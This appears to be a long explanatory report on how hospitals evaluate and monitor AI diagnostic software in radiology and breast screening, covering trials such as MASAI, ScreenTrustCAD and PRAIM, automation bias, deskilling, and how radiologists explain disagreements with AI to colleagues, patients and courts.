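A hospital could look for shared misses by having experts reread a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. With 15 misses in about 3,600 scans, the experts would have to reread about 240 scans for each miss they found. Starting from patients who later turn out to be ill takes less effort. For example, when a patient has a burst aneurysm, the department can reopen the old scan and see what the radiologist and the AI recorded.

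Screening programmes can do this with interval cancers, though not every one is an error, because some tumours grow too fast to have been visible earlier. According to the review that Green Prophet describes, AI could identify between about 5% and 78% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, depending on the study. That range is too wide for a programme to predict its own figure. The reviewers also warn that when AI finds a cancer on the old mammogram of a woman already known to have developed one, this doesn't prove that it would have led to an earlier diagnosis in practice.

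### Discussing cases with colleagues

Radiologists need to review the log of disagreements to learn much from it. In peer-learning meetings, they discuss instructive errors, usually without naming the person who made them. The aim is to learn from the case rather than score the radiologist. For disagreements with the AI, the group could first look at the scan without the software's output, then see the output, and then learn the outcome.

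The choice of cases affects how much colleagues trust the software. Sutter Health says early users have identified several "good catch" cases, including aneurysms and brain bleeds. These are encouraging and worth showing, but a Northwell meeting that presented only good catches would draw on the AI's 55 successes and omit its 30 misses and 46 false alarms. Several readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment assumed that a commercial product would miss very little, and seeing a few of those 30 missed aneurysms might have changed their minds.

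Radiologists may hesitate to log an error if a manager or a lawyer could use it against them. Keeping names out of the meeting helps, but the department still needs to know who made each reading if it wants to offer extra training. It could keep the named results separate from the teaching cases and share them only with the radiologist concerned.

### Noticing when the software changes

Good results from a silent run can go out of date. If the hospital buys a scanner, lowers the radiation dose or installs a software update, the AI may perform differently on the same kind of patient. Routine use may not reveal the problem. Sánchez describes an example from outside radiology, a model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The model was already in clinical use when an independent test found an accuracy of 0.63, not far above guessing.

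Researchers can test how a scanner affects AI findings by using a phantom, an object that stands in for a patient. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* used a model head with three aneurysms and varied the dose and the way the computer built the images. Because the head never changes, any change in the AI output must come from the scan. The main result was that the AI detected aneurysms inconsistently as the dose varied. A hospital could repeat such a test whenever it changes a scanner setting, although a single model head can't represent the variety of real patients.

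When diagnostic software is updated, it makes sense to run the old and new versions on the same stored scans. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* did this with aneurysm software to see whether the newer version produced fewer false alarms. The comparison is fair even if the scoring rule is rather lenient, because the same rule is applied to both versions on the same scans. According to the paper, even experts struggle to mark aneurysms under 3 mm consistently, so a hospital can't expect a precise comparison for the smallest ones.

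Software can also fail by returning no result. At the hospital in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, a separate program identifies the body part and scan type, checks the image quality and passes suitable scans to the right algorithm. If someone renamed a scan type and the program no longer recognised it, the algorithm might never receive those scans. The system sends a written result even when it finds nothing, so radiologists could notice a missing one. A department can check for this by counting the scans without a result each day, without needing to know which patients have aneurysms.

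A fall in accuracy takes longer to see. Suppose a hospital has 20 patients with aneurysms a month, and its AI normally misses 15% of them, or three. By chance, it will miss six or more in about one month in 15. If its true miss rate doubles to 30%, it will miss six or more in only about 58% of months. An alarm set at six misses would therefore sometimes go off when accuracy hadn't fallen, and could still take a few months to detect a serious decline.

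### What registries and incident reports can add

Ten such hospitals could detect the change much sooner by pooling their logs in a shared registry. Together they would record 200 aneurysms a month, and a rise from 30 misses to 60 would be far outside the usual variation. Pooling works well when a faulty update reaches all ten at once. A problem with one hospital's new scanner would add only about three misses to the total and would be easy to overlook, so the registry would also have to report each hospital separately.

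Hospitals also have to record the same things. The hospital in the phantom study used Aidoc's software to flag aneurysms of any size, as the software's European approval allowed, but the US clearance covered only those above 5 mm. Two hospitals could therefore use the same product and report very different false-alarm rates. A study summary on Aidoc's website gives a sensitivity of 96.4% and a positive predictive value of 90.6%, compared with 84.6% and 78.2% at Northwell. Differences in patients, settings or how investigators confirmed an aneurysm could contribute to the gap.

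The easiest registry to build would compare AI output with signed reports automatically, but it would count the radiologist's errors as correct. At Northwell, such a comparison would have counted all 101 AI-only findings as false alarms. The AI's positive predictive value would have appeared as 52% instead of 78%, and its sensitivity as 73% instead of 85%. Those numbers could still reveal a sudden change, but they would be a poor guide to whether the software is worth using.

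Incident databases collect cases of suspected harm. The main US one, the FDA's MAUDE, covers all medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but they need not report malfunctions that harmed nobody. Each entry describes an event but doesn't record how many scans the same software read correctly. The FDA warns that under-reporting makes the database unsuitable for calculating how often devices fail.

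Errors in AI reading seem especially likely to go unreported. If a radiologist catches an aneurysm the AI missed or dismisses a false alarm, no one is hurt and the hospital doesn't have to report anything. If both the radiologist and the AI miss the aneurysm, the case looks like an ordinary human error, because the radiologist signed the report. By the time the patient falls ill, the hospital may no longer know which version of the software was running or whether its output was on the screen. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, and a rise in reports after publicity about one error may only mean that people have started looking for errors.

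### How residents explain their changes

Residents have the most to learn from disagreements with the AI, but they can also avoid learning by adopting its answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, which showed that AI often raised residents' confidence without changing their grade, also reports the reasons they gave for changing a grade. They made 216 changes in 2,230 readings. For 79 of these changes, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for 70, they said they trusted the AI over their own judgement. They gave another or unclear reason for the remaining 67.

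The first reason could help residents learn, because they return to the image and see what they missed. With the second, they get an answer without seeing how to reach it. The changes didn't reliably improve the grades. Of the 216 changes, 131 moved the grade closer to that of two expert radiologists and 80 moved it further away. Exact agreement with the experts barely rose, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The clearest gain was among breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, where the share that residents graded the same way rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

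Residents were easiest to sway when they were unsure. They changed 27.0% of the grades given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5. When the AI found nothing, they lowered 67 grades and raised 12. Some of the lowered grades were presumably right, but the residents were sometimes giving up a judgement based on more information than the AI had. It had analysed only ordinary mammograms, while they had also seen tomosynthesis images, which show the breast in thin layers.

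The study couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second look, because all ten residents reread the same cases with AI four weeks later, with their first answers in front of them, and no group reread them without AI. It also didn't test whether the residents learned anything. A test of learning would have them read new mammograms without AI some months later and compare their results with those of residents who had trained without it.

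AI may help training more when it chooses the cases than when it supplies the answers. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a study that used AI to track which diseases each resident had seen during the day and to supply teaching cases for those they hadn't. The residents still have to read those cases themselves. Seeing a wider range of disease ought to help, though it doesn't guarantee that they will read cases better. A department could add scans from its own log to the teaching set, so that residents see the AI's typical mistakes before they rely on it.

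### Whether radiologists lose skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In one study in Sánchez's review, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely.

The study compared two periods, so other changes could explain the drop, such as a different mix of patients or a busier schedule. Sánchez classes the drop as a signal that needs confirming. Of the nine studies the review appraised in detail, this was the only one on skill retention, and none measured it in radiologists. Watching video from a camera is different from reading a scan, so the drop may not be the same size in radiologists.

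The evidence that AI helps while it is switched on is stronger. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors detected an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Both results could be true, because a doctor might find more with AI than before they started using it, and less when it is switched off. That loss of skill would matter during a software failure or after a move to a hospital without the software. A radiologist who has lost some skill will also catch fewer of the AI's misses.

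Residents who have always had AI may never develop the ability to read scans alone, whereas a consultant who has done so for 15 years could lose it. A before-and-after study of these residents would find no decline, because they have no earlier period without AI to compare.

Departments that use AI as a second look after reporting could track how well radiologists read without it, because every scan has an unaided first reading. If a radiologist found 72% of known aneurysms one year and 65% the next, with similar patients and the same method of confirming the aneurysms, the department would have a reason to investigate. With concurrent reading, the department would have to hide the AI output on some scans to measure this. It could show the output once the radiologist had finished, so those patients would still benefit from it.

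## Screening trials that reduce the number of human readings

A hospital that uses AI as a second look keeps every human reading, so it may find more disease but doesn't save reading time. Breast screening programmes hope AI can take over some of the reading. In much of Europe, programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, so they could drop one reading and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram.

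In Germany the two radiologists work independently. If either finds a mammogram suspicious, they discuss it with at least one senior colleague, and the programme recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In southern Sweden the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, and two radiologists reassess difficult cases together. Both meetings are forms of arbitration. Double reading still misses cancers. Screening detected only about 70% of them in German data from 2011 to 2016, cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

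AI can remove readings in three main ways. The table shows the effect on an invented programme of 10,000 women, leaving out arbitration.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Radiologists who see a low-risk mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 20,000 | 2 |
| AI replaces one of the two readers | 10,000 | 1 |
| Two radiologists read the riskiest 10%, one reads the rest | 11,000 | 1 |
| AI clears 60% as normal, two radiologists read the rest | 8,000 | 0 |

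### What went wrong with computer-aided detection

US radiologists were using software on mammograms long before the current AI products existed. The older software, called computer-aided detection, marked spots that might be cancer. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for the use of these products in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using them on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

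Large studies then found little or no benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been due to chance. Radiologists found more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, without a matching rise in invasive ones.

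Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared about 626,000 digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Those who read both ways had lower sensitivity when they used it. Neither study was randomised, but together they gave Medicare little reason to keep paying for the software.

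Early laboratory tests showed that the software could mark cancers, including some that radiologists had overlooked, but not what radiologists would do with the marks in daily work. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the software puts two false marks on each mammogram, a radiologist sees about 2,000 false marks for every five cancers and may learn to ignore the correct marks too. Current software makes far fewer false marks, but a programme still can't predict how its radiologists will perform with the software from its accuracy on stored mammograms. That requires testing the radiologists and the software together in ordinary screening.

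### The MASAI trial

The strongest test so far is the Swedish MASAI trial. In January 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with results, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

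Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

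Radiologists saw the score from the start. Marks were available only for scores of 8 and above, and radiologists had instructions to switch them on at the end of their reading. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the prevalence effect, hoping that radiologists would overlook fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk and raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk.

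The table combines these results with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Gommers also led the Radboud eye-tracking experiment.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Arbitration meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
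| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings. The reading count includes arbitration. Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 mammograms an hour, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

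The advantage grew during the trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Sánchez points out that this difference was not quite statistically significant. Subtracting those figures from the final ones leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and to trust it more, though the increase could also be due to chance.

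### What the interval cancers add

Interval cancers help show whether AI-supported screening overlooks dangerous tumours, because they include those that screening missed and that then grew large enough to notice. Counting the cancers found at screening can't show this. The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening doesn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target.

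The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as a panel of European experts notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), but some news reports presented it as proven. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

The rates work out to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from appearing between rounds. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so the group screened without AI should still have about 65 more undetected tumours than the AI group. If radiologists find those extra tumours at the next screening round, AI has led to earlier diagnosis. If some never appear, AI has led to overdiagnosis, the treatment of tumours that would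 have done no harm.

Higher sensitivity doesn't show whether the additional cancers were harmful. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of known cancers that screening found, and detecting harmless tumours would also raise that share. The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring, because 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of in situ cancer didn't increase. But the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers were harmful.

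The trial was also limited to one Swedish region and one make of X-ray machine, and Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The trial did not include a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI. It shows that the arrangement as a whole did better than standard double reading, but a programme that kept both readers and added AI might have found even more cancers.

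### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as one of two readers

ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Two radiologists and the software each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it. Because every woman had all three readings, the investigators could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

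One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. After the discussions, recalls were 4% lower with AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023). The comparison is fair because all the combinations apply to the same women. But both radiologists still read every mammogram, so the study couldn't show whether a radiologist would behave differently as the only human reader.

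AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the Stockholm team fully replaced one reader with AI in routine screening in 2023, after which the detection rate rose and recalls fell. Other changes over the same period may have contributed. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a team in the Netherlands led by Ritse Mann also found that one radiologist plus AI detected more cancers than two radiologists.

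### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German PRAIM study was the largest, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. It tested a kind of sorting that could reduce the number of readings, although it didn't remove any itself. The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a "safety net" alert only if a radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It gave no advice on the remaining 42% or so, where it was less certain.

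Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were about the same. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

These rates depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in it, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. That left more cancers in the group without AI and made the uncorrected difference much smaller, 6.4 compared with 6.0 per 1,000. The correction gives the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group. Several alternative methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction.

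The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a far better ratio than with computer-aided detection. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts.

The normal tags allow a rough test for automation bias. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms, or 1 in 7,745. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 1 in 4,287. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36. Radiologists might have overlooked the missing 16 because the software had tagged the mammograms normal. However, the difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists had chosen which mammograms to read with AI. They also recalled a slightly larger share of the normal-tagged women in the AI group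 (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they had stopped checking those mammograms.

### Why arbitration can increase

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI reduces human readings but can create more disagreements. Suppose two radiologists each flag 300 of 10,000 mammograms, 200 of them the same. Arbitration must then review the 400 flagged by at least one reader. If AI replaces one radiologist, flags 400 and agrees with the other radiologist on only 150, the number rises to 550. AI and a radiologist tend to overlap less than two radiologists do because they make different mistakes, which is also why the combination can find more cancers.

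*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase of 38% in ScreenTrustCAD. It also cites an Australian evaluation in which human readings fell by 41% while arbitration rose by 11%. In MASAI the arbitration rate hardly changed (3.8% compared with 3.7%). The software in that trial did not count as a reader, and a high score led to a second reading rather than a meeting.

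The extra arbitration doesn't cancel the saving. Diagnostic Imaging quotes the ScreenTrustCAD team's estimate that, for every 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with AI saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 discussions. Each extra discussion would have to take as much work as 64 readings to use up the time saved. But discussions need several radiologists at once, often senior ones, and concern the hardest cases, so a department short of experienced staff may notice the increase more than these figures suggest.

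Whether a correct AI flag helps the patient also depends on arbitration. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, in a follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists in arbitration relied differently on flags from AI than on flags from colleagues, which may have reduced the benefit of AI. Sossavi and colleagues describe the same result as radiologists giving too little weight to the AI's flags.

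### How second readers treat an AI opinion

Sossavi and colleagues tested this directly on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then saw the boxes and made the final decision, so there was no separate arbitration. Half of the time, chosen at random, the second reader knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

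| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The AI gave the second readers more errors to correct. The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. Second readers removed many of its false alarms, but specificity remained lower than when a radiologist read first.

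When the first opinion was wrong, second readers were more likely to correct it if it came from the AI than if it came from a human (odds ratio 2.14). This is less than a doubling of the probability. For example, if second readers corrected 40% of wrong human opinions, they would correct about 59% of wrong AI opinions. Second readers also corrected more cases when they knew who had read first (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

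Most of this effect came from second readers dismissing false alarms, so although it looks like the opposite of automation bias, it is much weaker evidence about whether they search for cancers the AI left unmarked. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct flags from the AI, while they dismissed no correct flags from radiologists. Since the AI and the radiologists had nearly the same sensitivity as first readers, those 13 dismissals are enough to explain why the AI-first arrangement missed more cancers.

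The study is a poor guide to recall rates in actual screening. Even when the results are adjusted to a realistic cancer prevalence, the readers would have recalled 17 to 21% of women, about ten times the rate in MASAI. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and many of the women had cancer. One of the authors works for the company that makes the AI.

### Why trials show benefit when wrong advice does harm

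In the Nottingham experiment, readers using AI overlooked many more of the cancers that the AI had missed, while radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI. These results are compatible because a trial counts every cancer, so its overall result already includes any harm from automation bias.

The AI's misses are a small part of that total. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, 208 of the 244 detected cancers had the top score and 36 had a lower one. The AI group finished 41 cancers ahead, after any losses from low scores leading radiologists to overlook cancers they would have found unaided. The trial could have shown the same lead even if radiologists had overlooked another 18 cancers in this way. As the aided-sensitivity formula shows, an overall gain can hide a serious drop in sensitivity for a few cancers.

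The thresholds in these trials also helped protect radiologists from uncertain advice. Many experiments attach advice to every case, including those that real software would score as uncertain. MASAI's software showed marks on only about three mammograms in ten, and PRAIM's gave no advice in the uncertain middle range. Both trials also withheld marks or alerts until the radiologist had read the images.

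A radiologist still read every mammogram, and two read those most likely to show cancer. A cancer that the software underrated still had one chance of detection in MASAI and two in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase, and this safeguard may weaken later if radiologists who have seen thousands of correct low scores search less carefully than those in the first year of a trial.

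### Reading without a radiologist

The case for letting AI clear mammograms alone starts with how few cancers radiologists find in the ones it rates as low-risk. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in every 5,000. In PRAIM, they found 20 in 154,891 mammograms that AI had tagged as normal. If two radiologists each spent the measured average of 39 seconds on every one of those mammograms, they would spend about 168 hours reading for each cancer found. PRAIM's radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women, so for every cancer they found, about 94 women without cancer had further tests.

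Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar calculation for 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which human readings would have fallen by about 70% and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. A programme that keeps one radiologist for every examination can save at most half its readings, so a 70% cut would leave many examinations with no human reader.

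Both are calculations on past readings rather than trials. They include the cancers that radiologists found among the cleared mammograms, but not those that everyone missed. Newer software may not find those missed cancers either. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older version, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. Some of those interval cancers were probably not yet visible.

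A programme would also struggle to notice if the software got worse. Radiologists could read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms as a check, but in PRAIM such a sample would have contained about one of the 20 cancers. The software also can assess only the images it receives. In MASAI, 169 women in the AI group were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump, and another 368 examinations got no score.

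The proposal goes further in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so removing that reading would leave no human reading. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest US public hospital system, told a conference, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI", if regulation allowed it. He expected large savings and said AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancers.

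ScreenTrustCAD partly supports him, since AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250. But radiologists discussed every mammogram the AI flagged before recalling anyone. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software rated most suspicious. Without radiologists, a hospital would have to recall many more healthy women or set a stricter threshold and miss more cancers. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, thinks the MASAI results may justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload but not to replace them, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

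European rules already permit some chest X-rays to go without a human reading. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports an X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves all others to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical problem. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities, with a sensitivity of 72.3% compared with 99.1% for the software. But at that sensitivity the software would have cleared only 8.5% of the X-rays, leaving radiologists to read the rest.

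## Explaining a disagreement with AI to colleagues, patients and courts

A radiologist reading a scan will sometimes disagree with the AI software, and other people may already have seen its output. The radiologist then has to explain the disagreement to the treating doctor, perhaps to the patient, and in rare cases to a court years later.

### A disputed brain bleed

In this invented case, a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and a weak right arm. The likely cause is a blocked artery in the brain. A clot-dissolving drug could help, but only within the first few hours and only if she isn't bleeding, so she has a CT scan to check. A few minutes later, software sends an alert about a possible bleed to the emergency physician's phone. The radiologist opens the scan and decides that the bright spot the software outlined is a harmless calcium deposit.

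Siding with the AI is not necessarily safer, because either error could be serious. If the radiologist is wrong, the drug could turn a small bleed into a fatal one. If the software is wrong and the physician believes it, the woman goes without the drug and may lose the use of her arm.

The physician may not know how much weight to give the alert. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* reports an FDA warning about similar software, which looks for blocked large arteries in the brain. The agency was concerned that health care providers might not realise the software is only for deciding which scans to read first. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues also showed that emergency physicians are about as easy to mislead as radiologists.

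### What the emergency physician needs to hear

A report that says only "no haemorrhage" doesn't tell the physician whether the radiologist knew about the alert. The physician needs to know what the software flagged, what the radiologist examined, why they rejected the flag, how sure they are and what would change their mind. As an illustration, the radiologist could say on the phone:

"The AI flagged a bright spot deep in the left side of the brain on Mrs Keller's CT. I've gone through the scan slice by slice and compared it with her scan from 2023. The spot was there then, it hasn't changed, and it's denser than fresh blood, so I'm calling it calcium. I've also searched the rest of the brain and see no bleed. I'm confident about the spot, but I can't exclude a bleed too small to show up yet. If she gets a severe headache, vomits or becomes drowsy, stop the drug, repeat the CT and call me."

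This explanation takes about 40 seconds. A rejection is much harder to explain when there is no earlier scan and the radiologist sees nothing inside the outline. They can then report only that they searched the area, found no blood and don't know what the software reacted to. A heat map won't supply the reason, and Pesapane advises radiologists to treat it as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance. In such a case, the radiologist should sound less certain and might ask a colleague to look at the scan while the physician prepares the drug.

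The radiologist's general record also affects how sure they can be. The table shows invented results for 1,000 emergency head scans, 100 of them from patients with a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a bleed, radiologist agrees | 86 | 2 |
| AI flags a bleed, radiologist rejects the flag | 4 | 88 |
| AI flags nothing | 10 | 810 |

The radiologist rejects 92 flags and is right about 88 of them. The chance of a bleed in a disputed case is therefore about 4%, or 1 in 23, before considering the details of the particular scan. An older scan showing the same spot makes a bleed much less likely, while motion blur leaves more doubt. Even a small remaining risk matters when the treatment could be fatal, so the physician needs to know which symptoms to watch for.

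### What to write down

The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, revised its standard on communicating imaging findings in 2025. The standard doesn't mention AI, but it covers a similar situation, in which the final reading differs significantly from a preliminary one. Under the standard, the radiologist should report the difference as soon as possible, in a way that reasonably ensures the treating doctor receives it, and record in the final report that they did so.

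The ACR considers a phone call or an in-person conversation appropriate for urgent findings. Electronic messages are also acceptable if the system documents that the recipient has acknowledged them. The ACR standard lists the date and time, the method, and the recipient's name as an example of a good record.

The ACR reserves the interpretation of scans for physicians, so an AI alert doesn't formally count as a preliminary report. But the reason for the rule still applies, because the emergency physician may already have decided against the drug after seeing the alert. It would make sense to treat a disagreement with the AI the same way. An illustrative entry in the report could read: "AI software flagged a possible haemorrhage in the left basal ganglia. This corresponds to a calcification unchanged since March 2023. No intracranial haemorrhage. Discussed with Dr Osei by telephone at 14:32."

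Without such an entry, the physician's own note may be the only record of the call, a risk the ACR points out for informal opinions. A note that reads "radiology happy with CT" leaves out both the reason for rejecting the flag and the warning about new symptoms.

A separate ACR standard, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, deals directly with AI. The college's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting (ACR, 2026). The standard mostly leaves decisions about disagreements to each department. ACR asks departments to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and whether they agreed with it, which some US states may require. Departments should also consider whether other staff and patients can see the output directly.

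The standard is firmer about unreviewed results, recommending against communicating or permanently storing AI output unless a qualified reader has made it part of the normal reporting process. The alert reached the emergency physician's phone without that step. Departments have a good reason to allow this, because the Northwestern silent run showed that an alert can be ready long before the radiologist calls. A department that wants the speed could label each alert as unconfirmed and send a second message once the radiologist has read the scan.

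At 20 seconds each, recording a reason for each of the 92 rejected flags in the example would take about half an hour per 1,000 scans. Phone calls take longer, but they are necessary only when someone else has seen the flag or may act on it. In breast screening, where the software may produce hundreds of false flags that only the radiologists see, a short entry in the department's log of disagreements is enough.

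Pesapane also wants radiologists to practise disagreeing aloud with AI in meetings with other specialists. If a surgeon hears only that the AI found a tumour and the radiologist didn't, the surgeon can't judge which is right. If the radiologist shows the old scan and points to the unchanged spot, the others can check the argument themselves.

### What to tell the patient

The ACR recommends making all imaging reports readily available to patients, for example through a website. The woman in the example could therefore read at home that AI had flagged a bleed in her brain, and she may not know what to make of it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a public that may be wary of AI in hospitals but also assumes that AI is never wrong.

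A doctor could prepare the patient by saying, for example, "A computer program checks scans for bleeding, and it marked a spot on yours. A specialist looked at that spot and at the rest of your scan. The spot is a bit of calcium that was already there three years ago. We don't think you're bleeding, and we'll watch you closely during the treatment."

Pesapane expects women to ask whether a computer read their mammogram, and he thinks the answer should include more than "yes". His team's surveys suggest that women are considerably more interested in discussing this than the profession has assumed. He gives no figures, and women's interest doesn't show how much detail they want.

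Telling every patient about every rejected flag would probably do more harm than good, because many healthy women would worry needlessly if they learned that a screening programme's AI had suspected cancer. A general notice that the programme uses AI and that a radiologist makes the decision might be enough for them. A specific explanation makes more sense if the patient can see the flag, or if it delayed or changed her treatment.

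Patients may also read AI-generated summaries of their radiology reports. An ACR handout advises them to use these summaries alongside guidance from their care team. If a summary of a disputed finding mentioned the AI's flag but left out the calcium, it would alarm the patient about something the radiologist had already ruled out.

### What mock jurors made of a missed bleed

If the woman had in fact been bleeding, she or her family might sue. In a US malpractice case, the jury decides whether the radiologist breached their duty of care, which roughly means doing less than a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. Researchers from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall University's law school tested how that judgement changes with the way a radiologist uses AI. They published the results in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State.

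The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI output. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports these results and a figure for a radiologist who missed the bleed without AI. The table also includes the brain-bleed result from the team's previous experiment.

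| How the radiologist missed the bleed | Share of participants who decided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI flag | 74.7% |
| One reading before the AI flag and one after | 52.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed (previous experiment) | 72.9% |
| No AI | 56.3% |

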